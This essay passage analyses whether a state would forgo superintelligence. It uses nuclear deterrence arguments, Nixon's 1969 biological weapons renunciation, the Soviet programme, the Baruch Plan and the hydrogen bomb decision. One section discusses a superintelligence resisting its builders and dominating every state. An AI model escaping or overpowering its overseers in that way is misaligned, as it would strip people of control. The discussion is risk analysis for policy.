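The political scientist James Fearon makes the most detailed argument that superintelligence would not give a country a decisive military advantage, in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). He uses "AGI" broadly enough to include superintelligence. He starts with North Korea, which the United States can't safely invade even though it has a tiny economy and less than half of South Korea's population. Nuclear weapons let a weak state destroy cities without first defeating an army. If that stays true, even enormous economic growth would not allow a country with superintelligence to conquer a nuclear-armed one.

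To change this, the leader would need either a disarming first strike or a nearly perfect defence. A disarming strike has to destroy submarines, road-mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stockpiles at about the same time. If the target has ten submarines at sea and the attacker has an independent 99% chance of finding and sinking each one, at least one will survive about one time in ten, and a single submarine can destroy many cities.

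Real chances would not be independent, because a sensor that could detect submarines throughout the ocean would expose them all at once, while a decoy that fooled the sensor might protect them all. Fearon argues that the attacker could not find out beforehand which situation it faced, because nobody can rehearse a first strike under real conditions. A superintelligence could run better simulations, but they would still rest on assumptions about equipment and people that it had never seen in a nuclear war.

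Fearon thinks a perfect defence is even less likely. Missiles can change course unpredictably, decoys are cheap, and a country that no longer trusted its missiles could smuggle small nuclear devices into its rival's cities, as criminals smuggle drugs. Russia has already developed a nuclear-powered torpedo, Poseidon, apparently in part because it feared American missile defences. If missile submarines could no longer hide in the oceans, Fearon notes, the nuclear powers could move them into large inland lakes, beyond the reach of enemy anti-submarine forces. LawAI, a legal research institute, adds that nuclear arsenals might resist interference partly because they are so primitive, since the first bombs contained no computing equipment.

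Aschenbrenner's side can reply that all these countermeasures take time. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) points out that the first of America's new Columbia-class submarines, formally begun in 2020, should be finished in 2031, and that the class is meant to serve until late in the century. Pruet and colleagues imagine AI speeding up undersea-sensing research tenfold from 2030. The field would then make a century's progress by 2040, before the last of the twelve planned submarines had gone on its first deployment. They suggest, for example, that AI could help discover superconductors that work at higher temperatures, which would make very sensitive magnetic detectors practical at sea. Nobody had confirmed such a breakthrough when they wrote, in February 2026.

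This reply is strong against a plan to rely on the same submarines for fifty years, but weaker against Fearon's cheaper measures, since a frightened government could within months deploy decoys, keep more bombers in the air or move its launchers more often. Someone would also have to build the sensors in large numbers and spread them across the oceans, probably in view of the country whose submarines they were meant to find.

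A different reply is that nobody can list what a superintelligence might invent. Aschenbrenner mentions "completely new paradigms", and Rendall and colleagues compare humans guessing whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power to gorillas guessing how humans might defeat them. Fearon answers that it is hard to discuss policy meaningfully if any capability can be assumed. The only rational course would then be to try to destroy all such work everywhere at once, by force if necessary. Racing would make little sense, because people could not trust even their own government with such powers. Rendall and colleagues object that a threat can be hard to conceive of and still be likely. They are right that ignorance doesn't justify confidence in deterrence, but it doesn't justify expecting deterrence to fail either.

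A leader considering a disarming strike would need to be almost certain that it would work, since one mistake could mean losing several cities, but a leader who feared such a strike would have reason to worry even if it had only a small chance of working. States could therefore have a powerful motive to race for superintelligence even if it were nearly useless for conquest. Karl Mueller, in another chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, likewise argues that stability depends on what decision-makers believe about the technology, whether or not they are right. Fearon's argument is a good reason to doubt that the advantage would be decisive, but it reduces the pressure on governments only if they accept it.

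### What the results of 2026 add

The predicted advantage in cyberattacks has become much more credible. By late 2026 the strongest AI models could break into a hardened, simulated company network without human help. In December, Anthropic and OpenAI each announced that it had used AI to find weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In February, Pruet and colleagues had already listed codebreaking among the advances that could upset deterrence, because a country that can't trust its communications may misread a crisis or act on a forged message. They also described "spiky" AI, which is extraordinary in a few areas and ordinary elsewhere, and gave cybersecurity as their example. A state might therefore gain a large advantage in cyber operations well before anyone built a superintelligence.

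These results still fall far short of disarming a nuclear power. Nobody was defending the simulated network, and the companies said the weaknesses did not affect the newer encryption standards meant to replace the old ones. Fearon says governments must already isolate nuclear command systems from other networks to a significant degree and could do so more strictly. For messages that still have to travel electronically, he suggests combining strong encryption with tables of random codes on paper. Even a successful cyberattack on command systems would probably disable them only temporarily, so the attacker would then have to attack physically or overthrow the government. The new evidence mostly supports what Hendrycks and colleagues call subnuclear dominance.

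Two companies found weaknesses in widely used cryptography at about the same time, so neither was far ahead of the other. This suggests that a lead might not last long, but both companies are American, and a rival state could be further behind.

### Whether being first is enough

Other critics doubt that the first country to build a powerful technology usually gains the most from it. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist known for his work on how technologies spread, and Allan Dafoe studied the military effects of earlier general-purpose technologies such as electricity. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) reports Ding and Dafoe's conclusion that states are rather unlikely to turn advances in AI quickly into military dominance. On this view, military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of the weapons that matter, such as drones, and an economy that can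 produce them. Slow diffusion also gives rivals time to copy the technology, which fits Dafoe's broader claim that military and economic competition eventually spreads a technology to everyone.

Unlike electricity, a superintelligence might redesign the factories, direct the robots and train the soldiers itself, removing the delays that slowed earlier technologies. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) offers a framework for telling temporary leads from self-reinforcing ones, and it allows that AGI may differ from past technologies in ways that make an early lead last. But some of the delays have little to do with a shortage of intelligence. Fearon points out that even a brilliant design for a drone swarm requires thousands of decisions about production and training, made by people who disagree and hide information from one another. Richard Danzig, a former US navy secretary, told Pruet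 and colleagues that AI's effect on the military depends mostly on how well the military absorbs it.

This disagreement affects how much a state would lose by forgoing superintelligence. If Ding and Dafoe are right, a country that spread narrower AI well through its industry and armed forces would keep most of the military benefit for many years, even against a rival with a more advanced system. But if a superintelligence could manage its own adoption across industry and the armed forces, narrower AI would be a poor substitute for it.

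Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that the leader might never get far enough ahead. They picture AI progress as a series of capability levels, in which a country at level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but not necessarily one at level 29. Rivals can often catch up more easily than the leader can advance, for instance by training their own models on the leading model's answers. They can also steal the leading model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum put AI companies in 2025 at level two or three on a common five-level scale of cybersecurity, where only the top level would keep out the best-resourced state attackers. A country that is falling behind may also try sabotage.

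Aschenbrenner himself warned in 2024 that American laboratories were so insecure that China could steal the key algorithms or a finished model, and he wants the laboratories locked down for that reason. His forecast of dominance therefore depends on security that did not exist in 2024. It also depends on AI research speeding itself up faster than rivals can copy the results. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that this could happen if each new system finds much more efficient algorithms for training the next one, but they think it is an open question whether those gains would soon shrink.

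### An advantage that nobody controls

The arguments so far assume that the builder controls the superintelligence. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute is among those who think this assumption is wrong. Rendall and colleagues cite him when they compare controlling a superintelligence that resists to small children controlling an adult. If he is right, the builder gains no military advantage, and Rendall and colleagues say the superintelligence might dominate every state, including the one that built it.

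Katzke and Futerman raise a similar concern without judging how likely loss of control is. A system that could defeat a superpower's armed forces could also defeat its maker's, so the more powerful the system, the worse it would be to lose control of it. The advantage is decisive only if capabilities rise extremely fast, and theorists expect the risk of losing control to be greatest when they do. Evidence that capabilities will rise that fast therefore strengthens both the military case for building superintelligence and the safety case against it.

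Even if someone controls a superintelligence, the state may not. Katzke and Futerman point out that whoever commanded such a system would have unprecedented power at home as well as abroad, probably too much for democratic checks to contain. An autocrat might see that power as a benefit, but a legislator in a democracy has good reason to see it as a drawback, even if the country became safer from foreign attack.

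Aschenbrenner wants the leading country to use part of its lead for safety work, and suggests it might have to delay for six months in the middle of the rapid rise to check that its systems are safe. Rapid progress makes a lead more valuable, but it also means the leader loses more by delaying. At ten times the normal pace, a six-month delay would erase five years of technological advantage. A country that started two years ahead would still be ahead after the delay, but one that started six months ahead would have no lead left.

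## Biological weapons: what the United States gave up and the Soviet Union kept

In November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, which use germs to kill or disable people, animals or crops, and would destroy its stocks. He asked the Soviet Union for nothing in return. Advocates of restraint cite this precedent more than any other. It seems at first to contradict the premise that states have forgone only what was worth little to them, because the army had worked on the weapons for 25 years and had recently shown that they could infect an area larger than a city. Secret documents, since declassified, record what Nixon's advisers thought the weapons were worth.

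### The review of 1969

Melvin Laird, the secretary of defence, asked for a review in April 1969 because he expected growing criticism of US chemical and biological weapons. American forces were using tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam, and in 1968 a nerve gas test in Utah had accidentally killed about 3,000 sheep. Nixon's national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, ordered the review on 28 May 1969 in National Security Study Memorandum 59 (NSSM 59), which asked the departments to assess both the threat from these weapons and their usefulness. *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs* (Wampler, 2001) follows the review through the declassified papers.

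By October, staff at the National Security Council, the president's main forum for foreign and military policy, had used the answers to estimate roughly what the weapons were worth. They accepted that germs were cheap, and potent enough for a small amount to infect hundreds of square miles. But they thought the effects were hard to predict or confine, and saw almost no use for the weapons in retaliation. The government would have to recognize an outbreak as an attack, identify the attacker and strike back, then wait for the enemy's population to fall ill. In an all-out nuclear war, germs would add little to the destruction. The staff concluded that lethal biological weapons had "no clearly defined military utility". They thought "incapacitants", which make people ill but rarely kill, might help in a first strike on a poor country that could not hit back.

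A study by the President's Science Advisory Committee also recommended ending all offensive work and destroying the stocks, and Lee DuBridge, Nixon's science adviser, wrote to Kissinger on 22 October to support the recommendation. The scientists thought germs were too slow and unpredictable to be much use to a country that already had nuclear weapons.

Only the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who lead the armed services, wanted to keep a full biological capability. The National Security Council's *NSC Review Group Meeting* (1969), the minutes of a 30 October discussion, records Rear Admiral Frank Vannoy putting their case to Kissinger, who asked why anyone would need germs in a war that had already gone nuclear. Vannoy answered that it depended on how much destruction the country wanted, and gave Western Europe as an example. He also imagined capturing an island with an incapacitant that would cause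 a high fever within two to four days and keep people in bed for a week or more, but acknowledged that some of the young, the old and the sick would die. Finally, he warned that if the superpowers ever agreed to strict limits on nuclear arms, the United States might face a strong Soviet biological arsenal with nothing to match it.

This insurance was cheap, since the production plant at Pine Bluff, Arkansas, cost about $5 million a year. But the country would not lose much by giving it up. Vannoy said the United States had no militarily significant quantity of lethal agent in stock, and Ronald Spiers of the State Department estimated that going from research to production would take two to three years from scratch.

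*U.S. Chemical and Biological Warfare Policy* (Mauroni, 2014) reprints the memo in which Kissinger put the choice to Nixon on 17 November. The argument for keeping the weapons was that they helped deter a biological attack, gave the president another strategic option and would take a long time to replace. The main argument against was that nuclear weapons already deterred such an attack. Every agency except the Joint Chiefs wanted to limit the programme to defensive research. When the council met the next day, General Earle Wheeler, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, argued for keeping biological weapons, but nobody backed him and he did not press the point.

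### Why Nixon kept chemical weapons

The military cared more about chemical weapons than biological ones. In October Vannoy had said the Joint Chiefs would fight to keep their lethal chemical weapons, but he did not say the same about biological weapons. Laird worried that people who opposed germ warfare would oppose chemical warfare too. That summer he told his staff to stop using the term "CBW", which lumped the two together, according to the Office of the Historian's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*. Nixon's order of 25 November, the National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), begins by abolishing the term. It then keeps chemical weapons for deterrence and retaliation, and ends all biological work except research for defence.

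Giving up one arsenal may therefore have helped protect the other. The renunciation also offered Nixon some relief from criticism over Vietnam, and he wanted the credit. The day after the announcement, he had Kissinger tell the White House staff that Lyndon Johnson could not have achieved it. Yet Wampler notes that neither Nixon nor Kissinger mentions the decision in his memoirs, which suggests that neither considered it a great sacrifice.

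The chemical decision is a useful comparison because the same people made it at the same time and under the same public criticism. Some officials argued that nuclear weapons made nerve gas unnecessary as well. But nerve gas works quickly enough to affect a battle, and its supporters saw it as a response stronger than conventional weapons and less drastic than nuclear ones. Mauroni, a former army chemical officer, still thinks that both chemical and biological weapons provided this intermediate option. In 1969 the argument persuaded Nixon only about chemical weapons, and he kept the US arsenal of about 30,000 tons, which was harder to replace than the biological one.

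### Evidence that the weapons worked

Some of the official reasons for giving up biological weapons were wrong. *Biological warfare* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2000) is a review by the weapons specialist Jonathan Tucker of *The Biology of Doom*, Ed Regis's history of the American programme. It describes a series of trials called Shady Grove, which Tucker dates to 1964 and the Department of Defense's *Shady Grove* (2001) dates to 1965. On 20 nights in the mid-Pacific, a Skyhawk attack aircraft sprayed a cloud of infectious bacteria into a steady breeze. Five light tugboats carrying caged rhesus monkeys waited at distances of up to 100 miles downwind. In the largest trial, a cloud 32 miles long travelled more than 60 miles before it stopped being infectious. If it kept its length, it swept over about 1,900 square miles, roughly three times the area of Greater London.

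Deseret News' *The Pentagon described the 12 tests as* adds that the germs included the bacteria that cause Q fever, which the army classed as an incapacitant, and tularaemia, which it classed as lethal. The Department of Defense says the wider programme studied how vulnerable American warships were. Tucker draws the more alarming conclusion that an aircraft could attack an entire city's population.

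He therefore calls Nixon's stated reasons "demonstrably false". Nixon had said that biological weapons were unpredictable and might cause global epidemics. But in the trials the germs had behaved fairly predictably in a wide range of conditions, and none of the agents in the American arsenal spread from person to person. Kissinger does not seem to have known this in October, when he asked whether an epidemic in Western Europe might spread to the east. Tucker thinks it plausible that Nixon wanted to mislead other countries into thinking biological weapons had little military use, so that poorer states would not seek a cheap answer to America's nuclear arsenal.

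The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, who had been lobbying against biological weapons since 1963, gives a similar reason in a Statecraft interview, *How to Ban Biological Weapons*. On a visit to Fort Detrick, the army's germ laboratory in Maryland, he asked a colonel why the army made anthrax. The colonel said it would be a cheaper strategic weapon than nuclear bombs. Meselson thought this was an excellent argument for stopping, because a country that can afford nuclear weapons benefits when strategic weapons are expensive and has good reason not to show others how to make a cheap one. Everyone at the October meeting agreed that a country could acquire biological weapons before nuclear ones.

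Nixon's message may have misled other countries about what the germs could do, but his own officials seem to have believed its claim that biological weapons had little military value. They wrote the same thing in top-secret papers. The trials showed that an aircraft could infect monkeys over a huge area, but not what use a commander would have for a weapon that takes days to work. Vincent McRae, from the White House science office, told Kissinger there was little data on how effective the weapons would be even against an island.

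Biological weapons could do enormous damage, but they added little to the American arsenal. Their most plausible use was to threaten a rival's cities, and nuclear weapons already did that faster and more reliably. Vannoy's insurance argument supports this reading, since he expected biological weapons to matter more if a treaty took nuclear weapons away. The United States gave up a potent weapon for which it had a substitute, which is roughly what the historical premise predicts.

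The United States also kept some ability to resume its offensive programme. Nixon's order allowed research into offensive uses where that was necessary for defence, and the Pentagon planned to cut its biological research budget from about $20 million a year to $10 million. The country also did not destroy all its stocks, which included 220 pounds of anthrax. In 1975 a Senate committee found that the CIA had kept a small collection of germs and toxins, including 100 grams of anthrax, in violation of the president's ban.

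### The Soviet programme

Nixon's decision led quickly to the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, the first treaty to ban an entire category of weapons of mass destruction. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded a programme it had begun in 1928. Cross and Carus write in *Is a biological weapons arms race on the horizon* (2025) that the Soviet programme employed tens of thousands of people, lasted more than six decades and probably developed effective munitions. Most other countries' programmes had fewer than 100 staff and never produced a working weapon.

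In 1979 anthrax escaped from a Soviet facility at Sverdlovsk, in the deadliest accident of any Cold War biological programme. American intelligence still badly underestimated the Soviet programme, which a former head of the National Intelligence Council called the most significant American intelligence failure of the Cold War. Confirmation came only in 1992, when President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the programme had existed. According to New Paradigms Forum's *Biosecurity, Biological Weapons Nonproliferation, and Their Future*, his admission covered the whole of the Cold War.

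American officials knew from the start that they could not detect cheating. The British draft they based their discussion on included no on-site inspections, only United Nations investigations when someone alleged a violation. Vannoy said that without inspections the United States had "zero capability" to find out whether a country could produce the weapons. Kissinger added that telling whether a plant's work was for attack or defence would be even harder.

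The officials accepted this because they wanted to stop anyway. William Cargo of the State Department pointed out that verification mattered less if the United States was going to limit itself to research regardless of a treaty. His colleague Richard Pedersen agreed that, after a unilateral decision, they could support a treaty for whatever it might add. Even if the Soviet Union cheated, the United States would be no worse off than if it had stopped without a treaty. This reasoning works only for a weapon that a country can safely do without while a rival has it.

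Later governments tried to add inspections. Meselson, who took part in one round of the talks, says the effort failed because the American drug industry's trade association opposed visits to factories. Merck's chief executive later told him the company would have welcomed them. The George W. Bush administration rejected a draft agreement in 2001, citing doubts that anyone could verify compliance and concern for defensive research and business secrets.

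Why the Soviet Union carried on is less clear. Cross and Carus attribute the few large military programmes mainly to internal politics, bureaucracy and fear of rivals. The fear had some basis. Wampler recounts that in 1964 a retired American general said spraying brucellosis bacteria over the Soviet Union could stop an invasion of Western Europe. The continuing defensive research and the CIA's hidden stock gave Moscow further reason to suspect that the Americans had never stopped. So little is known of any Soviet plan for using the weapons in battle that Cross and Carus report doubts about whether one existed. The Soviet programme may therefore have employed tens of thousands of people without a clear idea of what the weapons were for.

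The Soviet case is a problem for any explanation of restraint that relies on marginal value alone. Like the United States, the Soviet Union had a huge nuclear arsenal as a substitute for biological weapons, which should have made them easy for both countries to give up. But the Soviet Union cheated on the Biological Weapons Convention and kept its program.

Regis calls Nixon's decision naive for this reason and counts it among the grandest failures in recent political history. Tucker thinks this is too harsh, because many more states would probably have sought the weapons if the United States had kept its own. The evidence that the decision had an immediate effect is weak. By Cross and Carus's count, active programmes peaked at ten in the late 1970s, after the convention had come into force. The number has fallen since, but nobody can say how many programmes there would have been without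 the American example.

The United States has not acted as if giving up its biological weapons was a terrible mistake. It has never rebuilt its arsenal, despite more than four decades of suspected or known violations by other countries. It challenged Moscow over Sverdlovsk, and in April 2025 it was still reporting that Russia and North Korea had offensive programmes.

### Low utility, revulsion and advocacy

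Cross and Carus believe that states have mostly done without biological weapons because the weapons are not very useful. Only about two dozen countries have had a programme since 1900, and only Japan, in China during the Second World War, has used the weapons on a large scale. They argue that states would have used the weapons more if they were useful. They also point out that challenges to the norm against the weapons have increased but the number of programmes has not, so the norm was probably not the main restraint on states.

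Non-use doesn't prove that biological weapons are useless. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, yet few people conclude that nuclear weapons are useless. States may also have avoided germ warfare because they found it shameful, which is roughly Tucker's view. He describes a visceral sense that the weapons are repugnant, rooted in an aversion to poison and disease, and traces efforts to outlaw toxic weapons to the Middle Ages. Regis objects that dying of an infection is no more painful than dying from a bullet or from radiation. That may be true, but people's disgust at a weapon need not depend on how much pain it causes.

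Revulsion did not stop either superpower from building the weapons, or the Soviet Union from keeping them. It may have had more influence on whether states used them and what they were willing to admit. Cross and Carus accept that nearly every country hides its programme because being exposed would harm the country. In the American papers of 1969, moral objections appear mostly as "political costs", which the staff weighed against a military benefit they thought was close to nothing.

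The best evidence that such costs could decide a case comes from toxins, the poisons that living things produce. Nixon's first announcement had left unclear whether it covered them. The Joint Chiefs wanted to keep all toxins, the State Department wanted to give them all up, and Laird wanted to keep only those that chemists could make without living organisms. Kissinger recommended Laird's position, but in February 1970 Nixon gave up all toxins.

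Meselson says Kissinger later told him that a passage about the president's credibility in one of Meselson's papers had made the difference. The passage borrowed a line from a *Washington Post* writer, who asked how Nixon could renounce nerve gas only to accept botulism. Kissinger also said that nobody much cared about toxins. Meselson was recalling, decades later, a conversation about his own influence, but his account fits the documents, in which the Joint Chiefs thought only one of the toxins, an incapacitant, was worth developing further. Fear of looking bad could settle the matter because officials saw little reason to keep toxin weapons.

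Meselson also had unusual access to Kissinger. The two had worked in neighbouring buildings at Harvard and eaten lunch together. He gave Kissinger several papers and a copy of *The Andromeda Strain*, Michael Crichton's novel about a deadly organism from space, which Kissinger passed on to the president. But Meselson had been making the same case for six years, and a 1966 petition to Johnson that he helped organise had not changed the policy, although thousands of scientists signed it. He succeeded once Congress and the press had discovered the programme and the defence secretary wanted a review.

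Advocacy and public criticism therefore best explain why Nixon took up the question in 1969. They probably also explain part of the difference from the Soviet Union, where no legislature or free press could embarrass the government over its programme. The best explanation for why Nixon found the decision easy, and why he gave up biological weapons but kept nerve gas, is that biological weapons had little military use.

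### If the weapons had been worth more

Almost everyone who advised Nixon to give up biological weapons argued that the country did not need them. His decision is therefore good evidence that a great power will destroy a potent weapon, without waiting for its rival, when it has something better. It is very weak evidence either way about whether a state would give up a technology that it expected to bring unmatched wealth or a decisive strategic advantage, because it did not show how much military value Nixon would have sacrificed.

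The United States valued chemical weapons more than biological ones and kept them in 1969. George H. W. Bush later cancelled the programme in anticipation of a global treaty, which provided for real inspections. This is slight evidence that a country can give up a more valuable weapon, though the decision came two decades later and on stricter terms. But chemical weapons were worth far less than Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to be.

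A decision to forgo superintelligence would lack two features that made the biological decision easier. Nixon could have reversed his decision, since the country needed only two or three years to restart production and had nuclear weapons to protect it in the meantime. If Aschenbrenner is right about how much a short lead matters, a state that took as long to restart work on superintelligence might be too late. Meselson's best argument was that biological weapons threatened to give weak states a cheap strategic weapon. That argument would lose much of its force, because the first superintelligence will probably be so expensive that only the richest states and companies can build it. It would apply again if others could cheaply copy or steal the finished system, because the leading powers would then be paying to arm their rivals.

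The Soviet programme is the more worrying precedent because it shows that a government may sign a ban and break it on a vast scale, even for a weapon of doubtful use. An agreement on superintelligence with no better checks would be unreliable if the signatories thought superintelligence was enormously valuable. The United States remained secure despite being deceived because its nuclear deterrent did not depend on Soviet honesty. A state that gave up superintelligence would have the same security only if nuclear deterrence still worked against a rival that had it, as Fearon argues and Aschenbrenner disputes.

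## Restraint in weapons that were expected to be decisive

Nixon could give up biological weapons because nuclear weapons were more effective for the same purpose. A harder test of the historical premise is whether any state has given up a weapon that its leaders thought could decide a war. Between 1946 and 1972, American and Soviet leaders had the chance to forgo the atomic bomb, the hydrogen bomb and a shield against nuclear missiles, but they agreed to forgo only the shield. Several smaller countries that could have built nuclear weapons decided not to.

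### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, offered to hand them over to an international agency. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, trace the offer to a report that a State Department committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal completed in March. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had run the wartime bomb laboratory, led the consultants who drafted it.

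The drafters thought that inspectors alone could not stop a country from cheating. They wanted a United Nations agency to own the raw materials for bombs and run every plant that could help make one. The agency would spread its plants among many countries so no country would be far ahead if the agreement broke down. The United States would give up its own bombs and plants in stages.

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom conservatives in Congress trusted, to present the plan in June. Baruch added swift punishment for violators, possibly including atomic attack, and denied the great powers a veto over that punishment. He also wanted the first step to be a survey of Soviet resources. Henry Wallace, the secretary of commerce, complained that the Soviet Union had only two bargaining advantages, its secret research and its unknown uranium supply, and that the United States was asking it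 to reveal both before the United States decided whether to continue negotiating.

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Every country would destroy its atomic weapons within three months of a treaty taking effect, though only the United States had any, and each country would punish its own violators.

The United Nations Atomic Energy Commission adopted Baruch's terms on 30 December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, according to a newspaper report in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*. But the Soviet Union could still veto the plan in the Security Council, and the Department of Energy's history says the plan was a dead letter by early 1947.

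American officials wanted the bomb to offset the much larger Soviet army in Europe, and many expected it to give them leverage in diplomacy. The Soviet Union built its own within three years, but they had expected it to take much longer, so the prospect of a race did not frighten them much. Stalin had ordered a crash programme in August 1945. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on cables from Stalin's archive, reports that he approved a proposal for permanent inspection bodies in November 1946. He may never have meant to let inspectors in. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up building his own bomb.

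Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the plan faced too many obstacles to succeed, and that better policymaking would probably not have saved it. Stalin would have seen any inspection thorough enough to reassure the Americans as a threat to his survival. By mid-1946 both governments were negotiating mainly for propaganda. ControlAI's *Cold War to Code War* draws the lesson that countries resist giving up sovereignty even when humanity would benefit. That lesson is true but incomplete, because Stalin also wanted the bomb.

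The American offer is therefore weak evidence that a great power will give up a decisive weapon, since the United States would have kept its bombs until the other side had made large concessions. One obstacle would be smaller for superintelligence because nobody has built it yet, so a prohibition would not require any country to surrender a working system while a rival had none. But a country with a long lead in research would still have to give up an advantage, though a smaller one than the United States had in 1946.

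### The hydrogen bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, and on 3 September an American aircraft collected radioactive air from the explosion. Some scientists and officials, led by the physicist Edward Teller, wanted to respond with a far larger weapon, the hydrogen bomb or "Super". It would use an atomic bomb to ignite deuterium, a cheap form of hydrogen. Adding more deuterium would make the explosion bigger, and the only limit was the difficulty of carrying the bomb to its target.

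The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian body in charge of American nuclear weapons, asked its General Advisory Committee, a panel of scientists chaired by Oppenheimer, whether to begin an all-out effort to build the hydrogen bomb. The committee met on 29 and 30 October 1949. Its members expected a bomb hundreds of times as powerful as existing ones, able to devastate hundreds of square miles, and thought a determined effort had a better than even chance of producing one within five years. All eight members present opposed the effort (General Advisory Committee, 1949).

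Six of them, including Oppenheimer and Lee DuBridge, wanted the United States to promise unconditionally never to build the weapon. They argued that the dangers to mankind "wholly outweigh" any military advantage, because the only reason to build so large a bomb was to destroy a vast area, and using it would mean slaughtering civilians. They hoped an American refusal would set an example. If the Soviet Union built the bomb anyway and used it, they argued, the United States could retaliate about as effectively with its large stock of atomic bombs. Twenty years later, as Nixon's science adviser, DuBridge supported giving up biological weapons.

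The Nobel laureates Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi signed a separate opinion. They called the weapon "an evil thing considered in any light" and wanted the president to invite other countries to pledge not to develop it. The pledge would not need inspectors, because nobody could be confident that a design worked without testing it, and the United States could probably detect a test from a distance. Like their colleagues, Fermi and Rabi counted on atomic bombs for retaliation if a country broke the pledge.

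The committee's members were repelled by the hydrogen bomb, but they also thought it would add little military value. They also recommended more atomic bombs, smaller ones for the battlefield, and work on "boosting" them with a little fusion fuel. They were therefore not asking the country to accept a serious military disadvantage.

The Atomic Energy Commission split three to two against building the hydrogen bomb. Its memorandum to Truman, *Development of a “Super” Bomb* (1949), estimated that by 1956 hydrogen bombs might not let the United States destroy much more territory than atomic bombs could. They might even make the country more vulnerable than the Soviet Union, because an enemy could bring a huge bomb into an American harbour by ship. But the commissioners also thought the Soviet Union could probably build a hydrogen bomb about as quickly as the United States.

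Henry Smyth, one of the majority, pointed out that a decision to hold back would be easier to reverse than a decision to go ahead. Gordon Dean objected that renunciation would give Moscow a potential monopoly. He wanted to try secret talks first and to build the bomb if they failed. He thought the bomb might deter a Soviet attack, or prove decisive if war came.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff (1949) told the secretary of defence on 23 November that it would be "intolerable" for the Soviet Union to have the hydrogen bomb if the United States did not, and that American restraint would not stop others. A special committee of Acheson, Lilienthal and the defence secretary, Louis Johnson, then recommended going ahead. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Making the H-Bomb* (2009) says that when the three met Truman on 31 January 1950, he asked whether the Russians could build it. They said yes, and he replied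 that there was no choice. The meeting lasted seven minutes by Lilienthal's watch, and a post on Oxford University Press's blog says Truman had already made up his mind.

Truman announced the same day that work on the hydrogen bomb would continue until there was a satisfactory plan for international control (Truman Library, *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb*, 1950). But he did not first offer Moscow the pledge that Fermi and Rabi had suggested, so his decision shows only that he would not give up the bomb unilaterally.

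Most of Truman's advisers could not have judged the hydrogen bomb's marginal value either. An essay in The New York Review of Books describes them as "flying blind". George Kennan, the State Department's head of policy planning, never knew how many atomic bombs the country already had.

### What waiting would have cost

The tests that followed were very close together.

| Date | Country | Type of bomb | Approximate yield |
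|---|---|---|---|
| 1 November 1952 | United States | First true hydrogen bomb ("Mike"), too bulky to use as a weapon | 10 megatons |
| November 1952 | United States | Very large atomic bomb ("King") | 0.5 megatons |
| 12 August 1953 | Soviet Union | Atomic bomb with some fusion fuel | 0.4 megatons |
| 1 March 1954 | United States | Hydrogen bomb that an aircraft could carry ("Bravo") | 15 megatons |
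| 22 November 1955 | Soviet Union | First true Soviet hydrogen bomb | Over 1 megaton |

The physicist Herbert York, who became the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory in 1952, later worked out what might have happened if Truman had followed his scientists' advice to hold back on the hydrogen bomb. In *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, York (1975) assumes that the Soviet Union would have pursued the weapon anyway.

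In his worst plausible case, the Soviet Union still tests a true hydrogen bomb in November 1955. But its test of August 1953 would have alarmed the Americans into a crash programme. With better computers and what they had learned from boosted bombs, they would have tested their own hydrogen bomb between September 1955 and April 1956. A gap of a few months would hardly have mattered, because a country needs several years to go from a first test to a large number of weapons. In the meantime, the United States would have had its big atomic bomb and a large stock of ordinary ones.

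York thought it more likely that the Soviet Union would have needed until 1957 or 1958 without American tests to show its scientists that a much better design existed. *The Race Accelerates* (Goncharov, 1996), a history of the Soviet programme, partly supports him. Reports of the Bravo test convinced the Soviet designers that the Americans had found an effective method, and they worked it out in March and April 1954. But they had been looking for a two-stage design since 1952, before the first American test, so York's estimate of the delay is a guess.

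York also saw a chance, well below even, of a much better outcome, in which the delay lasted until Eisenhower and Khrushchev were in power and they agreed to do without the weapon. American restraint would probably not have moved Stalin. Soviet officials had been studying the weapon for years before Truman's order, though they discussed speeding up their programme within four days of it. Andrei Sakharov, one of the weapon's main designers, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin would have taken American restraint for a trick or a sign of weakness.

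York makes a good case that the United States could have safely delayed the hydrogen bomb, but only because it could catch up in time and had a substitute in the meantime. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that extra nuclear weapons add little once a country can retaliate after any attack, and they see no obvious point at which AI would stop adding strategic value. If they are right, a late start on superintelligence could leave a country at a far greater disadvantage than a late start on the hydrogen bomb.

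### The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

A shield against missiles could make a first strike possible, even though it seems purely defensive. Suppose a country has 1,000 missiles and a surprise attack destroys 950 of them. The attacker's shield might stop the remaining 50, even if it could never stop all 1,000, and the attacker would escape retaliation. Each superpower therefore had reason to want a shield and to fear the other side's shield.

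In May 1972 Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed a treaty that banned nationwide missile defences. Each country could keep two sites with 100 interceptors apiece. In 1974 they cut the limit to one site each. The treaty also banned testing defences based at sea, in the air or in space.

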